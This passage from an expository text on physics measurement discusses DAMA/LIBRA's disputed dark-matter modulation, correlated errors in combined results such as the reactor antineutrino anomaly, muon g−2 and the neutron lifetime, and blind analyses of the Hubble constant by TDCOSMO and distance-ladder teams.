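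Suppose the background falls steadily by an amount a each year. At the start of a cycle the rate is a/2 above that cycle's average, and by the end it is a/2 below. The next cycle has a lower average, so the remainder jumps back up to a/2. With x as the fraction of the cycle that has passed, the remainder and the yearly wave that best fits it are

$$r(x) = a\left(\tfrac12 - x\right), \qquad r_{\text{fit}}(x) = \frac{a}{\pi}\sin(2\pi x)$$

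The false wave peaks a quarter of the way through the cycle. If each cycle starts in early September, the peak comes in early December, when a dark matter signal should be at its lowest. If the background rises instead, the wave turns upside down and peaks in early June.

To produce DAMA's modulation of about 10 events per day per tonne per keV, the yearly rise a would have to be 10π, or roughly 32, which is 4% of the background. The actual cycles were less regular than in this example. *Final model independent result of DAMA/LIBRA-phase1* (2013) lists starting dates from July to November.

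The COSINE-100 collaboration applied a similar procedure to its own data and reported a significant modulation with a phase almost opposite to DAMA's (Adhikari, Yu and Lee, 2022, *An induced annual modulation signature in COSINE-100 data by DAMA/LIBRA's analysis method*). It also simulated DAMA/LIBRA without dark matter, assuming that the detector's background had the same composition as COSINE-100's. The procedure again produced a modulation in the simulated data, about as large as DAMA's but with the opposite phase.

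DAMA answered in *Dark Matter* (2022) that the effect "has no way to mimic" its signal. DAMA's cycles begin before the expected minimum in December and end after the expected maximum in June, so a decaying background could only make a real modulation look smaller. DAMA added that COSINE-100's rate falls steeply with time while its own does not, and that the two experiments' detectors differ. It also repeated its analysis with a term added for a steadily declining background.

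DAMA is right about the direction, and COSINE-100's test supports this. Adhikari and colleagues say that their result does not directly explain DAMA's, but the test shows that subtraction can create a modulation of the right size. DAMA's high significance therefore does not rule out this error. The remaining possibility is that the background rises. Radioactive contamination normally decays, and Martinez and colleagues find it hard to justify a steady rise on physical grounds. At 4% a year, the background would have grown by more than a quarter over seven cycles. A full record of the event rate would show whether such a rise happened, but DAMA has not made its data public.

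ANAIS and COSINE-100 avoid the problem by modelling how their backgrounds decline over the whole run. They have also released their processed data, so other physicists can repeat the fits.

### What the replications leave unexplained

If dark matter caused DAMA's modulation, the replications should have detected it too. Their results make that explanation very unlikely, though the main remaining doubt is how much light recoiling nuclei produce. The results do not show that the modulation is absent from DAMA's data, nor do they identify its cause. A seasonal effect at Gran Sasso, or a fault in DAMA's equipment or event selection, would not necessarily appear in the experiments in Spain or South Korea.

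DAMA says it has investigated every such effect anyone has proposed, including changes in temperature, radon, electronic noise and detector calibration. Other physicists have suggested cosmic-ray muons, whose rate underground varies with the seasons, and helium leaking into the light sensors. Martinez and colleagues consider these unlikely to reproduce the signal's size and timing every year.

Two newer projects could narrow down the cause of DAMA/LIBRA's annual modulation. One of them, SABRE, plans to run one detector at Gran Sasso and another in a gold mine in Australia. A dark matter signal would peak in June at both sites, while an effect that follows the local seasons should peak about six months apart. SABRE has tested individual crystals at Gran Sasso but has not yet installed the full detectors.

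The COSINUS team is commissioning a detector at Gran Sasso that cools pure sodium iodide to within a few thousandths of a degree of absolute zero and measures both heat and light. The heat gives a recoil's energy without a quenching factor, and comparing the heat with the light shows whether a particle struck a nucleus or an electron. The first version will have only eight crystals of 30 grams each, so the team plans to compare the total number of nuclear recoils with DAMA's signal instead of looking for a yearly pattern. The team will still need the quenching factor of DAMA's crystals to convert that signal into recoil energies.

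DAMA/LIBRA stopped taking data in 2024, and INFN, Italy's national institute for nuclear physics, still keeps its crystal detectors at Gran Sasso. Martinez and colleagues want physicists to measure their purity, quenching factors, calibration and response to changes in the laboratory. OPERA's physicists found the fault in their experiment by inspecting the equipment, and explaining DAMA's result may also require outsiders to examine the original detectors.

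## How errors are shared by experiments that seem independent

ANAIS and COSINE-100 used crystals from the same company, so a peculiarity of those crystals could bias the results of both experiments. Physicists call this a correlated error, meaning one that shifts several results in the same direction because of a shared cause. When separate teams agree because of such an error, their agreement can look like confirmation.

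### What separate collaborations have in common

Experiments can share sources of error, such as the simulation programs that CDF and D0 used and the proton models behind their W masses. Teams that measure cosmic distances with gravitational lenses can share an assumption about how mass is spread through the lensing galaxies. If every group treats its background as exactly known, as LEPS did, every group will overstate the significance of its result. Physicists also move between collaborations and take their software and habits with them.

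Shared calibration errors are harder to notice because the calibration often comes from outside the experiment. During the first five years of LEP, nobody knew that passing trains affected measurements of the Z boson's mass. *Not Normal* describes how current leaked from an electric railway, ran through the accelerator's vacuum pipe and altered the magnetic field. The LEP detectors all relied on the same beam energy calibration, so comparing their results could not have exposed the problem.

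### What ten correlated results are worth

Suppose that n results all have the same uncertainty σ and that every pair has the same correlation ρ. To find the uncertainty of their average, add n terms of σ² (one for each result) and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ² (one for each ordered pair), divide by n² and take the square root:

$$\sigma_{\text{average}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

If ρ is zero, this becomes the familiar σ/√n. Otherwise the n results are worth only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones.

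| Correlation ρ | Ten results are worth | An unlimited number is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With a correlation of ρ = 0.3, ten results give less information than three independent ones, and adding more results with the same correlation would never give as much as four.

It is hard to estimate ρ from the scatter of the results, because shared errors cancel when physicists compare the results with one another. If the error bars include the shared part, χ² should be about (n − 1)(1 − ρ). For ten results with ρ = 0.3, that is 6.3 instead of the 9 expected for independent errors, which is too small a difference to stand out. If the teams don't know about the shared error and have left it out of their error bars, the results will scatter by the expected amount around a wrong value.

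### Choosing the correlation

Physicists usually combine correlated results using BLUE (best linear unbiased estimate), the most precise weighted average. To find the correlations, they split each result's uncertainty into its sources and decide which sources the results share. For example, if two results each have a separate uncertainty of 0.8 and a fully shared uncertainty of 0.6, each has a total uncertainty of 1 and their correlation is 0.6², or 0.36.

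Analysts often have to judge whether two results share a source of error fully, partly or not at all, for example when two groups use different versions of one simulation. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) warns that assuming full correlation is not always the cautious choice. For two results with uncertainties of 1 and 2, the combined uncertainty is 0.89 if their correlation ρ is 0 and rises to 1.00 at ρ = 0.5. Beyond that point the less precise result gets a negative weight and the combined uncertainty falls, to 0.74 at ρ = 0.9 and to zero at ρ = 1. Because the answer depends so heavily on ρ in this range, *Combining parameter values or p-values* (2017) suggests that it may not be sensible to combine such results at all.

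### The missing reactor antineutrinos

In a nuclear reactor, uranium and plutonium nuclei split into fragments that emit antineutrinos as they decay. A nearby detector registers the few antineutrinos that strike a proton and turn it into a neutron and a positron. In 2011, physicists compared the counts from many reactors with a new prediction and found a deficit with a significance of 2.5σ. *Impact of Fission Neutron Energies on Reactor Antineutrino Spectra* (2018) puts the deficit at about 6%, in measurements going back to the early 1980s.

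Larger experiments then found the same deficit. Daya Bay in China recorded 4.7 million candidate events over 3,158 days. *Comprehensive Measurement of the Reactor Antineutrino Spectrum and Flux at Daya Bay* (An, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports a count 5.0% below the 2011 prediction, with an experimental uncertainty of 1.2%.

One possible explanation was a new particle. If some antineutrinos turned into "sterile" neutrinos, which do not feel the weak force, detectors would miss them. But every detector had fallen short of the same prediction, which physicists call the Huber–Mueller model. It relied mainly on measurements made in the 1980s at the Institut Laue-Langevin (ILL) in France:

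1. Physicists exposed thin foils of uranium-235 and two kinds of plutonium to neutrons from a reactor and measured the energies of the electrons that came out.
2. They used targets with known reactions to convert the number of electrons they detected into a number per fission.
3. Each decay releases a fixed energy, which the electron and the antineutrino share. The physicists fitted the electron energies with about 30 simple decays and worked out the antineutrinos that each would emit.

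*Revival of the Reactor Antineutrino Anomaly* (Giunti, Li and Zhang, 2026) lists 28 measurements of the antineutrino count. In its table, 18 of these share some experimental uncertainty with at least one other, in two cases because physicists used one detector at two sites. With the Huber–Mueller model, the average ratio of measured to predicted counts is 0.934, with an uncertainty of about 0.024. Several individual measurements are more precise than this average. The prediction has an uncertainty of about 2.5% that affects every ratio in the same way, so adding detectors could not reduce it.

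### An error in the prediction

Physicists found ways to test for sterile neutrinos without relying on the predicted total number of antineutrinos. The share of antineutrinos that turn into sterile neutrinos should depend on how far they have travelled, so STEREO and PROSPECT compared antineutrino energies at different distances from a reactor. *Neutrino Anomalies and Tensions* (Barčot, Serao and Capolupo, 2026) reports that neither experiment established that this change happens, though their results do not rule out every kind of sterile neutrino.

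As reactor fuel burns, its share of uranium-235 falls and its share of plutonium-239 rises. Sterile neutrinos should remove about the same fraction of antineutrinos from either isotope, but Daya Bay found that most of the deficit came from uranium-235.

Physicists at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow therefore repeated part of the ILL work. They measured the electrons from uranium-235 and plutonium-239 together, so they didn't need to know how many neutrons had struck the foils. Kopeikin, Skorokhvatov and Titov (2021) report in *Reevaluating reactor antineutrino spectra with new measurements* that ILL's ratio of electrons from uranium to electrons from plutonium was too high by a factor of 1.054 ± 0.002. They suspect the calibration of ILL's final uranium measurement, which ILL's physicists made with the reactor at 4 megawatts but calibrated at 57. ILL's physicists had put the uncertainty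 in the measurement's overall scale at 1.8%, a third of the apparent error.

The error also affected a later experiment in Germany that seemed independent. Physicists there measured the electrons from uranium-238, but they set the scale of their data using ILL's result for uranium-235, so Kopeikin and colleagues had to correct both results.

The correction lowers the prediction for Daya Bay from 6.15 to 5.90 (in units of 10⁻⁴³ cm² per fission), close to the measured 5.84 ± 0.07. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A ratio can't show whether the uranium value was too high or the plutonium value too low, and Kopeikin and colleagues blamed uranium partly because Daya Bay itself, like STEREO, had detected fewer antineutrinos from it than predicted. *Reactor antineutrino anomaly in light of recent flux model refinements* (2021) points out that the deficit would grow if the plutonium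 value was at fault. An earlier study of ILL's calibration had also found no clear evidence of a bias.

Summation calculations give the correction better support. They use nuclear databases to add up the decays of individual fission products, and don't use ILL's electron measurements for uranium-235. They also predict fewer antineutrinos from uranium-235 than the Huber–Mueller model does.

### Where the deficit stands

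Giunti and colleagues compared the measured counts with four predictions.

| Prediction | Method | Measured/predicted | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber–Mueller, 2011 | Mainly ILL's electron data | 0.934 | 2.6σ |
| Estienne, Fallot and others, 2019 | Summation | 0.960 | 1.2σ |
| Kurchatov Institute, 2021 | Corrected electron data | 0.983 | 0.6σ |
| Perissé and others, 2023 | Summation | 0.955 | 2.2σ |

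The 2023 calculation gives almost the same ratio as the 2019 calculation, though it seems to revive the deficit. The two differ mainly in their uncertainties. The 2019 calculation came without any, so Giunti and colleagues assumed 5% for most isotopes. The 2023 calculation gives about 3%, with the errors for different isotopes treated as almost unrelated. When Giunti and colleagues replaced the 2023 uncertainties and correlations with those of the Kurchatov prediction, in which the errors nearly all move together, the deficit fell from 2.2σ to 0.8σ.

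In Daya Bay's paper, An and colleagues quote the same 2023 calculation as 5.92 ± 0.19 and find that their measurement agrees with it. The total uncertainty depends on a judgement about how the errors for the four isotopes are related. Using the isotope uncertainties that Giunti and colleagues list, it would be about 0.13 if the errors were unrelated and 0.20 if they moved together. The four isotopes produce many of the same fission products, so a wrong database entry should affect several predictions at once. This makes the larger uncertainty more plausible and the revived deficit less plausible.

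The new calculation is not fully independent of the old prediction either, because four of its eight authors also co-wrote the 2011 paper that supplied the Mueller part of the Huber–Mueller model.

All the predictions also have the wrong energy spectrum. Daya Bay and other experiments detect too many antineutrinos around 5 MeV, by more than 5σ compared with the Huber–Mueller model and by 3σ compared with the 2023 calculation. Changing a prediction's overall scale can't remove an excess around one energy. *Report of the Topical Group on Artificial Neutrino Sources for Snowmass 2021* (2022) suggests that the cause may be an input common to all the isotopes and both methods, such as the assumed shape of the electron spectrum in each decay. If so, the two methods still share an error. A mistaken calibration probably explains much of the original 6% deficit, but physicists can't be sure what remains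 until they settle the uncertainties of the predictions.

### The prediction for the muon

The Muon g−2 experiment could reveal undiscovered particles only if theorists knew what the Standard Model predicted. The least certain part of that prediction comes from quarks that briefly appear and disappear around the muon. For the consensus value published by Aoyama, Asmussen and colleagues (2020), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, theorists inferred this part from collisions of electrons and positrons:

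$$a_{\text{quarks}} = \left(\frac{\alpha m_\mu}{3\pi}\right)^2\int \frac{\hat K(s)}{s^2}\,R(s)\,ds$$

Here R(s) describes how often the collisions produce hadrons, s is the square of the collision energy, K̂(s) is a known function, α is the strength of electromagnetism and m_μ is the muon's mass. The factor 1/s² gives most of the weight to low energies, where the collisions mainly produce pairs of pions. A 1% error in R at every energy would change the muon's predicted a by about five times the final experimental uncertainty.

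Several groups of theorists calculated this integral from the same measurements of pion pairs, made by SND, CMD-2, BABAR, KLOE and BESIII. Agreement between the groups therefore tested their methods but not the data. BABAR and KLOE already disagreed, and the 2020 consensus included an extra uncertainty to allow for this. The CMD-3 experiment in Russia then published a result that differs from KLOE's by more than 5σ (Hertzog and Hoferichter, 2025, *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon*).

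Physicists are now checking an assumption shared by several of these experiments, whose simulations had treated pions as points without internal structure when correcting for extra photons. CMD-3's team found that such a simulation could not reproduce the directions in which pions emerged in its experiment, and that including the pions' structure solved the problem. This did not change CMD-3's overall rate, but a similar effect could change the rates from BABAR, KLOE and BESIII, which use a different technique. Preliminary results are inconclusive. BABAR's new analysis almost matches its old one, while SND's new result is closer to CMD-3's than its earlier one was.

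Theorists can avoid these data by calculating the effect of the quarks directly on a computer, with space and time divided into a grid, or lattice. Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, adopted an average of such calculations, based on 17 papers by eight collaborations. They left the electron–positron data out of the main quark contribution because they could neither average the conflicting results nor find a scientific reason to reject any of them. This raised the predicted value by more than the uncertainty stated in 2020:

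$$a_{\text{predicted}} = 0.001\,165\,920\,33 \pm 0.000\,000\,000\,62$$

The measured value is only 0.6 standard deviations above the prediction. The earlier sign of new physics has gone, but the prediction is about four times less precise than the measurement, so a smaller discrepancy could still be hidden. Aliberti and colleagues also combined the lattice results in five ways and got similar answers, so the average doesn't depend much on the method of combination. This doesn't rule out an error in the lattice calculations themselves.

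### How often error bars are too small

Henrion and Fischhoff found in 1986 that error bars were too small for the physical constants they examined. In *Not Normal*, David Bailey tested whether this is true more generally, using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from physics, medicine and comparisons between laboratories. Each quantity had at least five measurements. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, Bailey divided the difference between the results by their combined uncertainty, calculated as if the two were independent. The first row of the table shows what to expect if the error bars are right and the errors follow a bell curve.

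| Pairs that disagree by more than | 1σ | 2σ | 3σ | 5σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 32% | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 41% | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Properties of stable particles | 31% | 9.1% | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| Nuclear physics | 38% | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Medicine | 47% | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 58% | 35% | 23% | 12% |

In particle physics, disagreements of more than 5σ were about 40,000 times as common as a bell curve predicts, while small disagreements were only slightly more common than expected. Most error bars are therefore reasonable, but a few results are badly wrong, and making every error bar a little longer would not solve that problem.

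The laboratories in the last row measured identical samples without knowing the expected value or one another's results, and they disagreed most. Expectations may pull results together in other fields, but the disagreement could also reflect the difficult chemical analyses that many of these laboratories were doing. A few leading national laboratories agreed much better when they measured physical standards.

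These figures probably understate the true errors, because an error that two results share cancels when Bailey subtracts one from the other. Measurements of stable particles made since 2000 agree with each other better than older ones do, but more than a third come from BABAR and Belle, two very similar experiments. Bailey can't tell whether the newer error bars are better or the results are more correlated.

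When results disagree, physicists often enlarge the combined error bar. Aliberti and colleagues did this for a smaller part of the muon prediction, for which two methods gave 103.3 ± 8.8 and 122.5 ± 9.0 (in units of 10⁻¹¹). The results differ by 1.5 standard deviations, so the group multiplied the combined uncertainty by 1.5, from 6.3 to 9.6. This helps only when the results disagree. If both methods had been wrong by the same amount in the same direction, the error bar would have stayed at 6.3.

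### How to look for a shared error

Bailey points out that nobody can change all the equipment, methods, theory and people between two measurements, so some shared errors may always escape notice. Physicists can still look for them in several ways:

- **Map the common inputs.** This means tracing each result back to its original data and calibrations. The uranium-238 measurement looked independent until someone checked how its physicists had set the scale.
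- **Replace one input at a time.** Giunti and colleagues did this with the reactor predictions, and the W-mass group did it with models of the proton. If a new input moves all the results together, their agreement is no evidence that the old input was right.
- **Use a method with different weaknesses.** Lattice calculations can go wrong in many ways, but a fault in the electron–positron data is not one of them.
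- **Treat very close agreement as a warning.** Overcautious error bars may explain why the B-meson lifetimes agreed so well, but a large shared error would produce the same pattern.

### Two ways to time a neutron

A neutron outside a nucleus lives for about 15 minutes on average before it decays into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino. Physicists measure this lifetime in two ways. In the bottle method, they trap very slow neutrons and count how many are left after different times. In the beam method, they count the decays in a known length of a neutron beam and compare that count with the number of neutrons passing through.

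*Improved measurements of neutron lifetime with cold neutron beam at J-PARC* (2024) gives an average neutron lifetime of 888.0 ± 2.0 seconds for earlier beam experiments that counted protons. The average of eight bottle measurements is 878.4 ± 0.5 seconds, more than 4σ lower. Anyone who had seen only those eight results would have had little reason to doubt them.

The two methods tend to err in opposite directions. A bottle experiment measures too short a lifetime if neutrons leak out or the walls absorb them, while a beam experiment measures too long a lifetime if it misses some of the protons. Physicists have considered whether protons could escape detection by passing their charge to leftover gas, though the J-PARC paper notes that others consider this effect negligible. The beam average also depends mostly on one experiment. *Detection of molecular hydrogen in a neutron beam lifetime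 experiment* (2025) gives an uncertainty of 2.2 seconds for the most precise beam measurement, which must therefore have about four fifths of the weight in the average.

Both methods could also be right. If about 1% of neutrons decayed into particles that nobody can detect, those neutrons would disappear from a bottle but would not produce protons in a beam.

The J-PARC experiment in Japan used the beam method but counted electrons instead of protons. *Fundamental Nuclear and Particle Physics At Neutron Sources* (2025) reports its result as 877.2 seconds, with a statistical uncertainty of 1.7 and a systematic one of about 4. This agrees with the bottle experiments and is 2.3σ below the earlier beam average. It is also evidence against invisible decays, which would produce neither protons nor electrons. A problem with counting protons is now the most likely explanation for the discrepancy,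 although 2.3σ is not enough to establish it.

Astronomers can estimate the neutron's lifetime from the amount of helium formed just after the Big Bang, which depends on how many neutrons survived long enough to become part of it. *Big Bang For Your Helium Buck* (2026) derives a lifetime of 873.0 ± 6.3 seconds from a new measurement of that helium. This agrees with the bottle experiments and is 2.4σ below the result from beam experiments that count protons. The estimate relies on the standard account of the early universe, but a leaking bottle or a missed proton could not affect it.

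## Measuring the Hubble constant blind

Different methods of measuring the universe's expansion rate disagree, as do those for the neutron's lifetime. Some give about 73 kilometers per second per megaparsec, while others give about 67. Anyone who measures the rate again knows both numbers and which one a new result would support, so several teams have hidden their results from themselves during the analysis. This protected the measurements from the teams' expectations, but not from errors in an assumption about galaxies that the early blind measurements shared.

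### Three routes to one number

The Hubble constant, H₀, is the universe's present expansion rate. A distant galaxy recedes at a speed v that grows with its distance D:

$$v = H_0 D$$

Astronomers give H₀ in kilometres per second per megaparsec (one megaparsec is about 3.26 million light years), and all values below use these units. If H₀ is 70, a galaxy 100 megaparsecs away recedes at about 7,000 km per second. Astronomers can measure a galaxy's speed precisely from how much its light is stretched, but its distance is much harder to measure. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Distance-Ladder Measurements of the Hubble Constant*, recall that astronomers were split between values near 50 and near 100 until a Hubble Space Telescope programme reported 72 ± 8 in 2001.

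The most precise direct route is the distance ladder, in which each method calibrates the next:

1. Geometry gives the distances to a few nearby "anchors". These are stars in the Milky Way, pairs of eclipsing stars in the Large Magellanic Cloud, and clouds of water vapour orbiting the centre of the galaxy NGC 4258.
2. The anchors contain Cepheids, pulsating stars whose period reveals their true brightness. Once astronomers have calibrated that relation, they use Cepheids to find the distances to galaxies where a type Ia supernova has exploded.
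3. Those galaxies establish the true brightness of type Ia supernovae, which astronomers can see much farther away. Comparing the distances of remote supernovae with their speeds gives H₀.

In 2022, the SH0ES team calibrated 42 supernovae in this way and found 73.04 ± 1.04. An error at the bottom of the ladder affects everything above it. Astronomers express these distances on a logarithmic scale of magnitudes, and an error Δμ in the anchors changes the result by

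$$\Delta\log_{10}H_0 \approx -0.2\,\Delta\mu$$

Underestimating the anchor distances by 0.05 magnitudes raises H₀ by 2.3%. For the true value to be 67.4 rather than 73.04, the distances would have to be underestimated by 0.17 magnitudes, ten times the uncertainty SH0ES gives for its Cepheid calibration.

Gravitational lenses give distances without a ladder. When a massive galaxy lies in front of a quasar (the bright core of a more distant galaxy), its gravity can bend the light into two or four images. The light in each image takes a different path, so when the quasar flickers, the images flicker at different times. The delay between two of them is

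$$\Delta t = \frac{D_{\Delta t}}{c}\,\Delta\tau$$

where c is the speed of light and Δτ comes from a model of the lens galaxy's mass. The time-delay distance, D_Δt, combines the distances to the lens, to the quasar and between the two. It is inversely proportional to H₀.

The third route starts from the early universe. The Planck satellite mapped the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light that telescopes can detect. Cosmologists fit the standard cosmological model, which has six adjustable parameters, to this map and use the fitted model to predict today's expansion rate, 67.4 ± 0.5. The prediction could be wrong even with perfect data if the model is wrong. It differs from the SH0ES value by 4.9σ, a disagreement that cosmologists call the Hubble tension.

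### What the lens modellers cannot see

A lens measurement involves many decisions. Astronomers monitor the quasar's images for years to measure the delays between them. Modellers fit high-resolution images of the system to work out how the lens galaxy's mass is distributed, and check the result against the speeds of the galaxy's stars. They also count galaxies near the line of sight and compare the counts with simulations to estimate how much other matter bends the light.

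TDCOSMO, a collaboration that several lens teams formed in 2020, hides the value of H₀ from its modellers throughout this work. Its software subtracts the average from the distribution of every quantity that could reveal H₀ before plotting it (Birrer, Buckley-Geer and colleagues, 2025, *TDCOSMO 2025*). The modellers can see the distribution's width and shape, but its average is always zero, so a result of 71 ± 4 would look the same as one of 76 ± 4.

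TDCOSMO subtracted a separate average for each of its three sets of lenses, so nobody could tell before unblinding whether the sets agreed. KTeV's secret offset hid less, because a constant offset leaves the difference between two results visible. Hiding the differences kept the TDCOSMO team from steering the sets toward agreement, but it also removed a way to notice mistakes.

The team wrote most of the paper before it knew the result. Four reviewers examined the analysis and five people checked the code. The collaboration then froze the analysis, unblinded it on 27 May 2025 and published the result without changing it.

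After the paper's first release, the team found a coding error. The program had applied one lens's estimate of matter along the line of sight to all eight lenses. Birrer and colleagues say their blinding had hidden the error. Correcting it lowered the main result by 0.5, a small fraction of its uncertainty, but raised one of the combined results by about 2. They made no other changes, which satisfies Lyons's rule that only an obvious mistake justifies a change after unblinding. The episode is still one of the clearest examples of the drawback Golub describes, since the blinding hid a real fault from the people best placed to find it.

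In the next measurement, *TDCOSMO 2026*, Birrer, Cappellari and colleagues (2026) chose their main analysis before unblinding it on 23 September 2026. They then changed one choice at a time to see how much each mattered. Most alternatives raised H₀. The main analysis gave 71.1, and the alternatives gave values between about 70.6 and 72.7, which are shifts of −0.2 to +0.7 times the uncertainty. The largest shift came from a description of stellar orbits that the team considers unsuitable for nine of its eleven galaxies. None of these shifts is large, but a team that chose its main analysis after seeing them could have moved its result noticeably towards the distance ladder's.

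The 2026 analysis was not completely blind, because eight of its eleven lenses had already contributed to the 2025 result. At least one of the new lenses also had a known value, 73.2 with an uncertainty of 6.5%, from a blind analysis by Sheu, Treu and colleagues in *TDCOSMO XXV*. The team therefore had a good idea of what the combined answer might be, but could not see how any of its decisions changed that answer.

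### The assumption behind the early blind results

Wong, Suyu and colleagues (2019), in *H0LiCOW XIII. A 2.4% measurement of H0 from lensed quasars*, combined results from six lenses. The team had analysed all but the first blind. They found H₀ = 73.3 (+1.7, −1.8), which agreed with the distance-ladder value from SH0ES at the time and was 3.1σ above Planck's. Blinding made it unlikely that the modellers had steered their results towards the SH0ES value. The team also tested whether the six lenses agreed with one another, and took their agreement as a sign that the error bars were large enough.

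However, all six models relied on similar assumptions about how a galaxy's mass thins out from its centre. The modellers used either a simple power law or a combination of stars and a standard profile for dark matter. They needed some such assumption because pictures of a lens cannot fully determine its mass. If κ describes the mass at each point in the picture, then the transformed mass

$$\kappa_\lambda = \lambda\kappa + (1-\lambda)$$

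produces images in exactly the same positions and with the same relative brightness, for any value of λ. Mathematically, this rescales the galaxy and adds a uniform sheet of mass, so physicists call the problem the mass-sheet degeneracy. A real galaxy has no infinite sheet, but a broad core of dark matter can have nearly the same effect near its centre.

The images stay the same, but the predicted delays change in proportion to λ, and so does the H₀ that modellers infer from the measured delays. Without outside data on the density of matter, the 2026 lenses would give an H₀ of about 75.5 if λ were 1, as the power law assumes. The team's best estimate of λ is 0.935, which lowers H₀ to 70.6.

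If real galaxies all differ from the assumed profile in the same way, every lens gives an H₀ that is wrong by about the same fraction. The lenses still agree with one another, so neither the consistency test nor blinding could have detected the error.

TDCOSMO's members dropped the assumption. By 2020 they had a seventh lens, and all seven gave 74.2 ± 1.6 with the old profiles. When they let λ vary and constrained it only with the motions of stars, the same lenses gave 74.5 (+5.6, −6.1). The central value hardly changed, but the uncertainty grew from about 2% to 8%, because most of the earlier precision had come from the assumed mass profiles of the galaxies.

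To recover some of it, the team added 33 lens galaxies that had no measured delays but could help determine λ. This lowered H₀ to 67.4 (+4.1, −3.2), the same central value as Planck's. The shift from 74.5 was within the errors, and the team could not tell whether it came from chance, a difference between the two sets of galaxies or a mistake. Better spectra later showed that the star speeds for the added galaxies had systematic errors of 3.3%. An error in those speeds produces an error twice as large in H₀, so this could have changed the result by more than 6%. Birrer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the combined value should be discarded because of the quality of the spectra, which anyone could judge without knowing H₀.

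### Regaining the lost precision

The later measurements keep λ free and rely on better observations of the stars.

| Analysis | Lenses | Galaxy profile | H₀ | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 6 | Assumed | 73.3 (+1.7, −1.8) | 2.4% |
| TDCOSMO, 2020 | 7 | Assumed | 74.2 ± 1.6 | 2.2% |
| TDCOSMO, 2020 | 7 | Free | 74.5 (+5.6, −6.1) | 7.9% |
| TDCOSMO, 2025 | 8 | Free | 71.6 (+3.9, −3.3) | 5.0% |
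| TDCOSMO, 2026 | 11 | Free | 71.1 (+2.4, −2.3) | 3.3% |

In 2025, the team had only a single average speed for the stars in seven of its eight lens galaxies. By 2026, it had maps of the stars' speeds across nine of eleven galaxies, including six maps from the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST). Maps help because a single average cannot separate a galaxy's mass from the shape of its stars' orbits.

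The maps also show that λ differs between galaxies. Sheu and colleagues found λ = 1.12 for their lens, about 2σ above 1, while another of the new lenses gave 0.89. The 2025 data were consistent with the same λ for every lens, but the 2026 data required a spread of about 9%. The average is still consistent with 1, so the old profiles may have been roughly right for a typical galaxy. But a team that fixes λ at 1 for every lens leaves out the real scatter between lenses, as well as a possible error common to all of them.

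TDCOSMO has tested some of its other shared inputs by replacing them. A separate team analysed JWST images of one lens with its own software and got consistent results. For another lens, two groups within the collaboration used different programs, and their results broadly agreed. Four measurements from lensed supernovae also agree with the 2026 value, though each has an uncertainty of 6 to 10%. Three of the four used supernovae lensed by galaxy clusters instead of single galaxies.

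### Blinding the distance ladder

The distance ladder also involves many small choices, such as which Cepheids to reject as outliers, how to correct for dust and chemical composition, and whether to treat supernovae as equally bright in different kinds of galaxy. In *A blinded determination of H0 from low-redshift Type Ia supernovae*, Zhang, Childress and colleagues (2017) argued that these choices leave plenty of room for human bias. They reanalysed the data behind SH0ES's 2011 result and kept H₀ hidden from themselves throughout the analysis and the first stage of refereeing.

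Zhang and colleagues obtained 72.5 ± 3.1 (statistical) ± 0.77 (systematic), compared with the original 73.8 ± 2.4. They started from the published brightness measurements of the supernovae and fitted the Cepheids and supernovae together, which checked the earlier calculation. Their result gives no sign that expectations had pushed the original value far from what the data support. But they used the same observations, so their analysis could not reveal a fault in them. Their value also had a total uncertainty of 4.4% and was only 1.6σ above Planck's current value. They intended the analysis as a trial of their method before applying it to SH0ES's larger 2016 data set.

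Other reanalyses show how much analysis choices can matter. When Efstathiou changed the rule for rejecting Cepheids in the 2011 data, H₀ fell to 72.5 ± 2.5. Rigault and colleagues argued that SH0ES had overestimated H₀ by about 3 because its calibrating supernovae were in galaxies still forming stars. Jones and colleagues repeated the analysis with more supernovae and found no significant effect.

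The main challenge to SH0ES from other distance-ladder measurements has come from the Chicago–Carnegie Hubble Program. The program grew out of a project to improve on the Hubble telescope's 2001 measurement, according to *Progress in Direct Measurements of the Hubble Constant* (2023). Its best-known method uses old red giant stars instead of Cepheids. These stars grow brighter until the helium in their cores ignites, which always happens at nearly the same brightness. Astronomers can therefore work out a galaxy's distance from how bright its brightest red giants appear.

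This method gave 69.8 ± 1.9 in 2019. *Dissecting the Hubble tension* (2026) reports a 2021 value of 69.8 ± 1.7. The 2021 value is 1.4σ above Planck's. It is 1.6σ below the SH0ES value if the two are independent, but Wong and colleagues note that the teams share some of the galaxies that calibrate their supernovae. As with LHCb's overlapping data, this could make the disagreement more significant than 1.6σ. Astronomers have argued ever since about whether red giants favour a lower H₀ or the two teams' methods differ in some other way.

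The programme's more recent work has not resolved the disagreement. *Status Report on the Chicago-Carnegie Hubble Program (CCHP)* (Freedman, 2024) describes JWST observations of ten galaxies that hosted eleven supernovae, with distances measured using red giants, carbon-rich stars and Cepheids. The Cepheids gave 72.05 ± 3.60, which is consistent with either side of the disagreement. *The Chicago Carnegie Hubble Program* (2025) compares the red-giant distances from JWST with the programme's older ones from the Hubble telescope and finds an average difference of only 0.002 magnitudes. The gap between 69.8 and 73.04 corresponds to about 0.1 magnitudes, so a fault in the older telescope's images is unlikely to explain it.

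### A vote before the calculation

In March 2025, about 40 astronomers met in Bern to combine the competing distance ladders. *The Local Distance Network* (Casertano, Anand and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group, which became the H0 Distance Network, tried to keep the answer from influencing its choices. Before calculating anything, the members voted on which methods were reliable enough for the main result. They also committed to publishing the value of H₀ whatever it turned out to be.

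The network combined the individual distance measurements in one fit, because averaging published values of H₀ would have counted shared calibrations several times. The fit tracked what the measurements had in common. If several methods rely on the distance to NGC 4258, for example, the fit treats an error in that distance as one error that affects them all.

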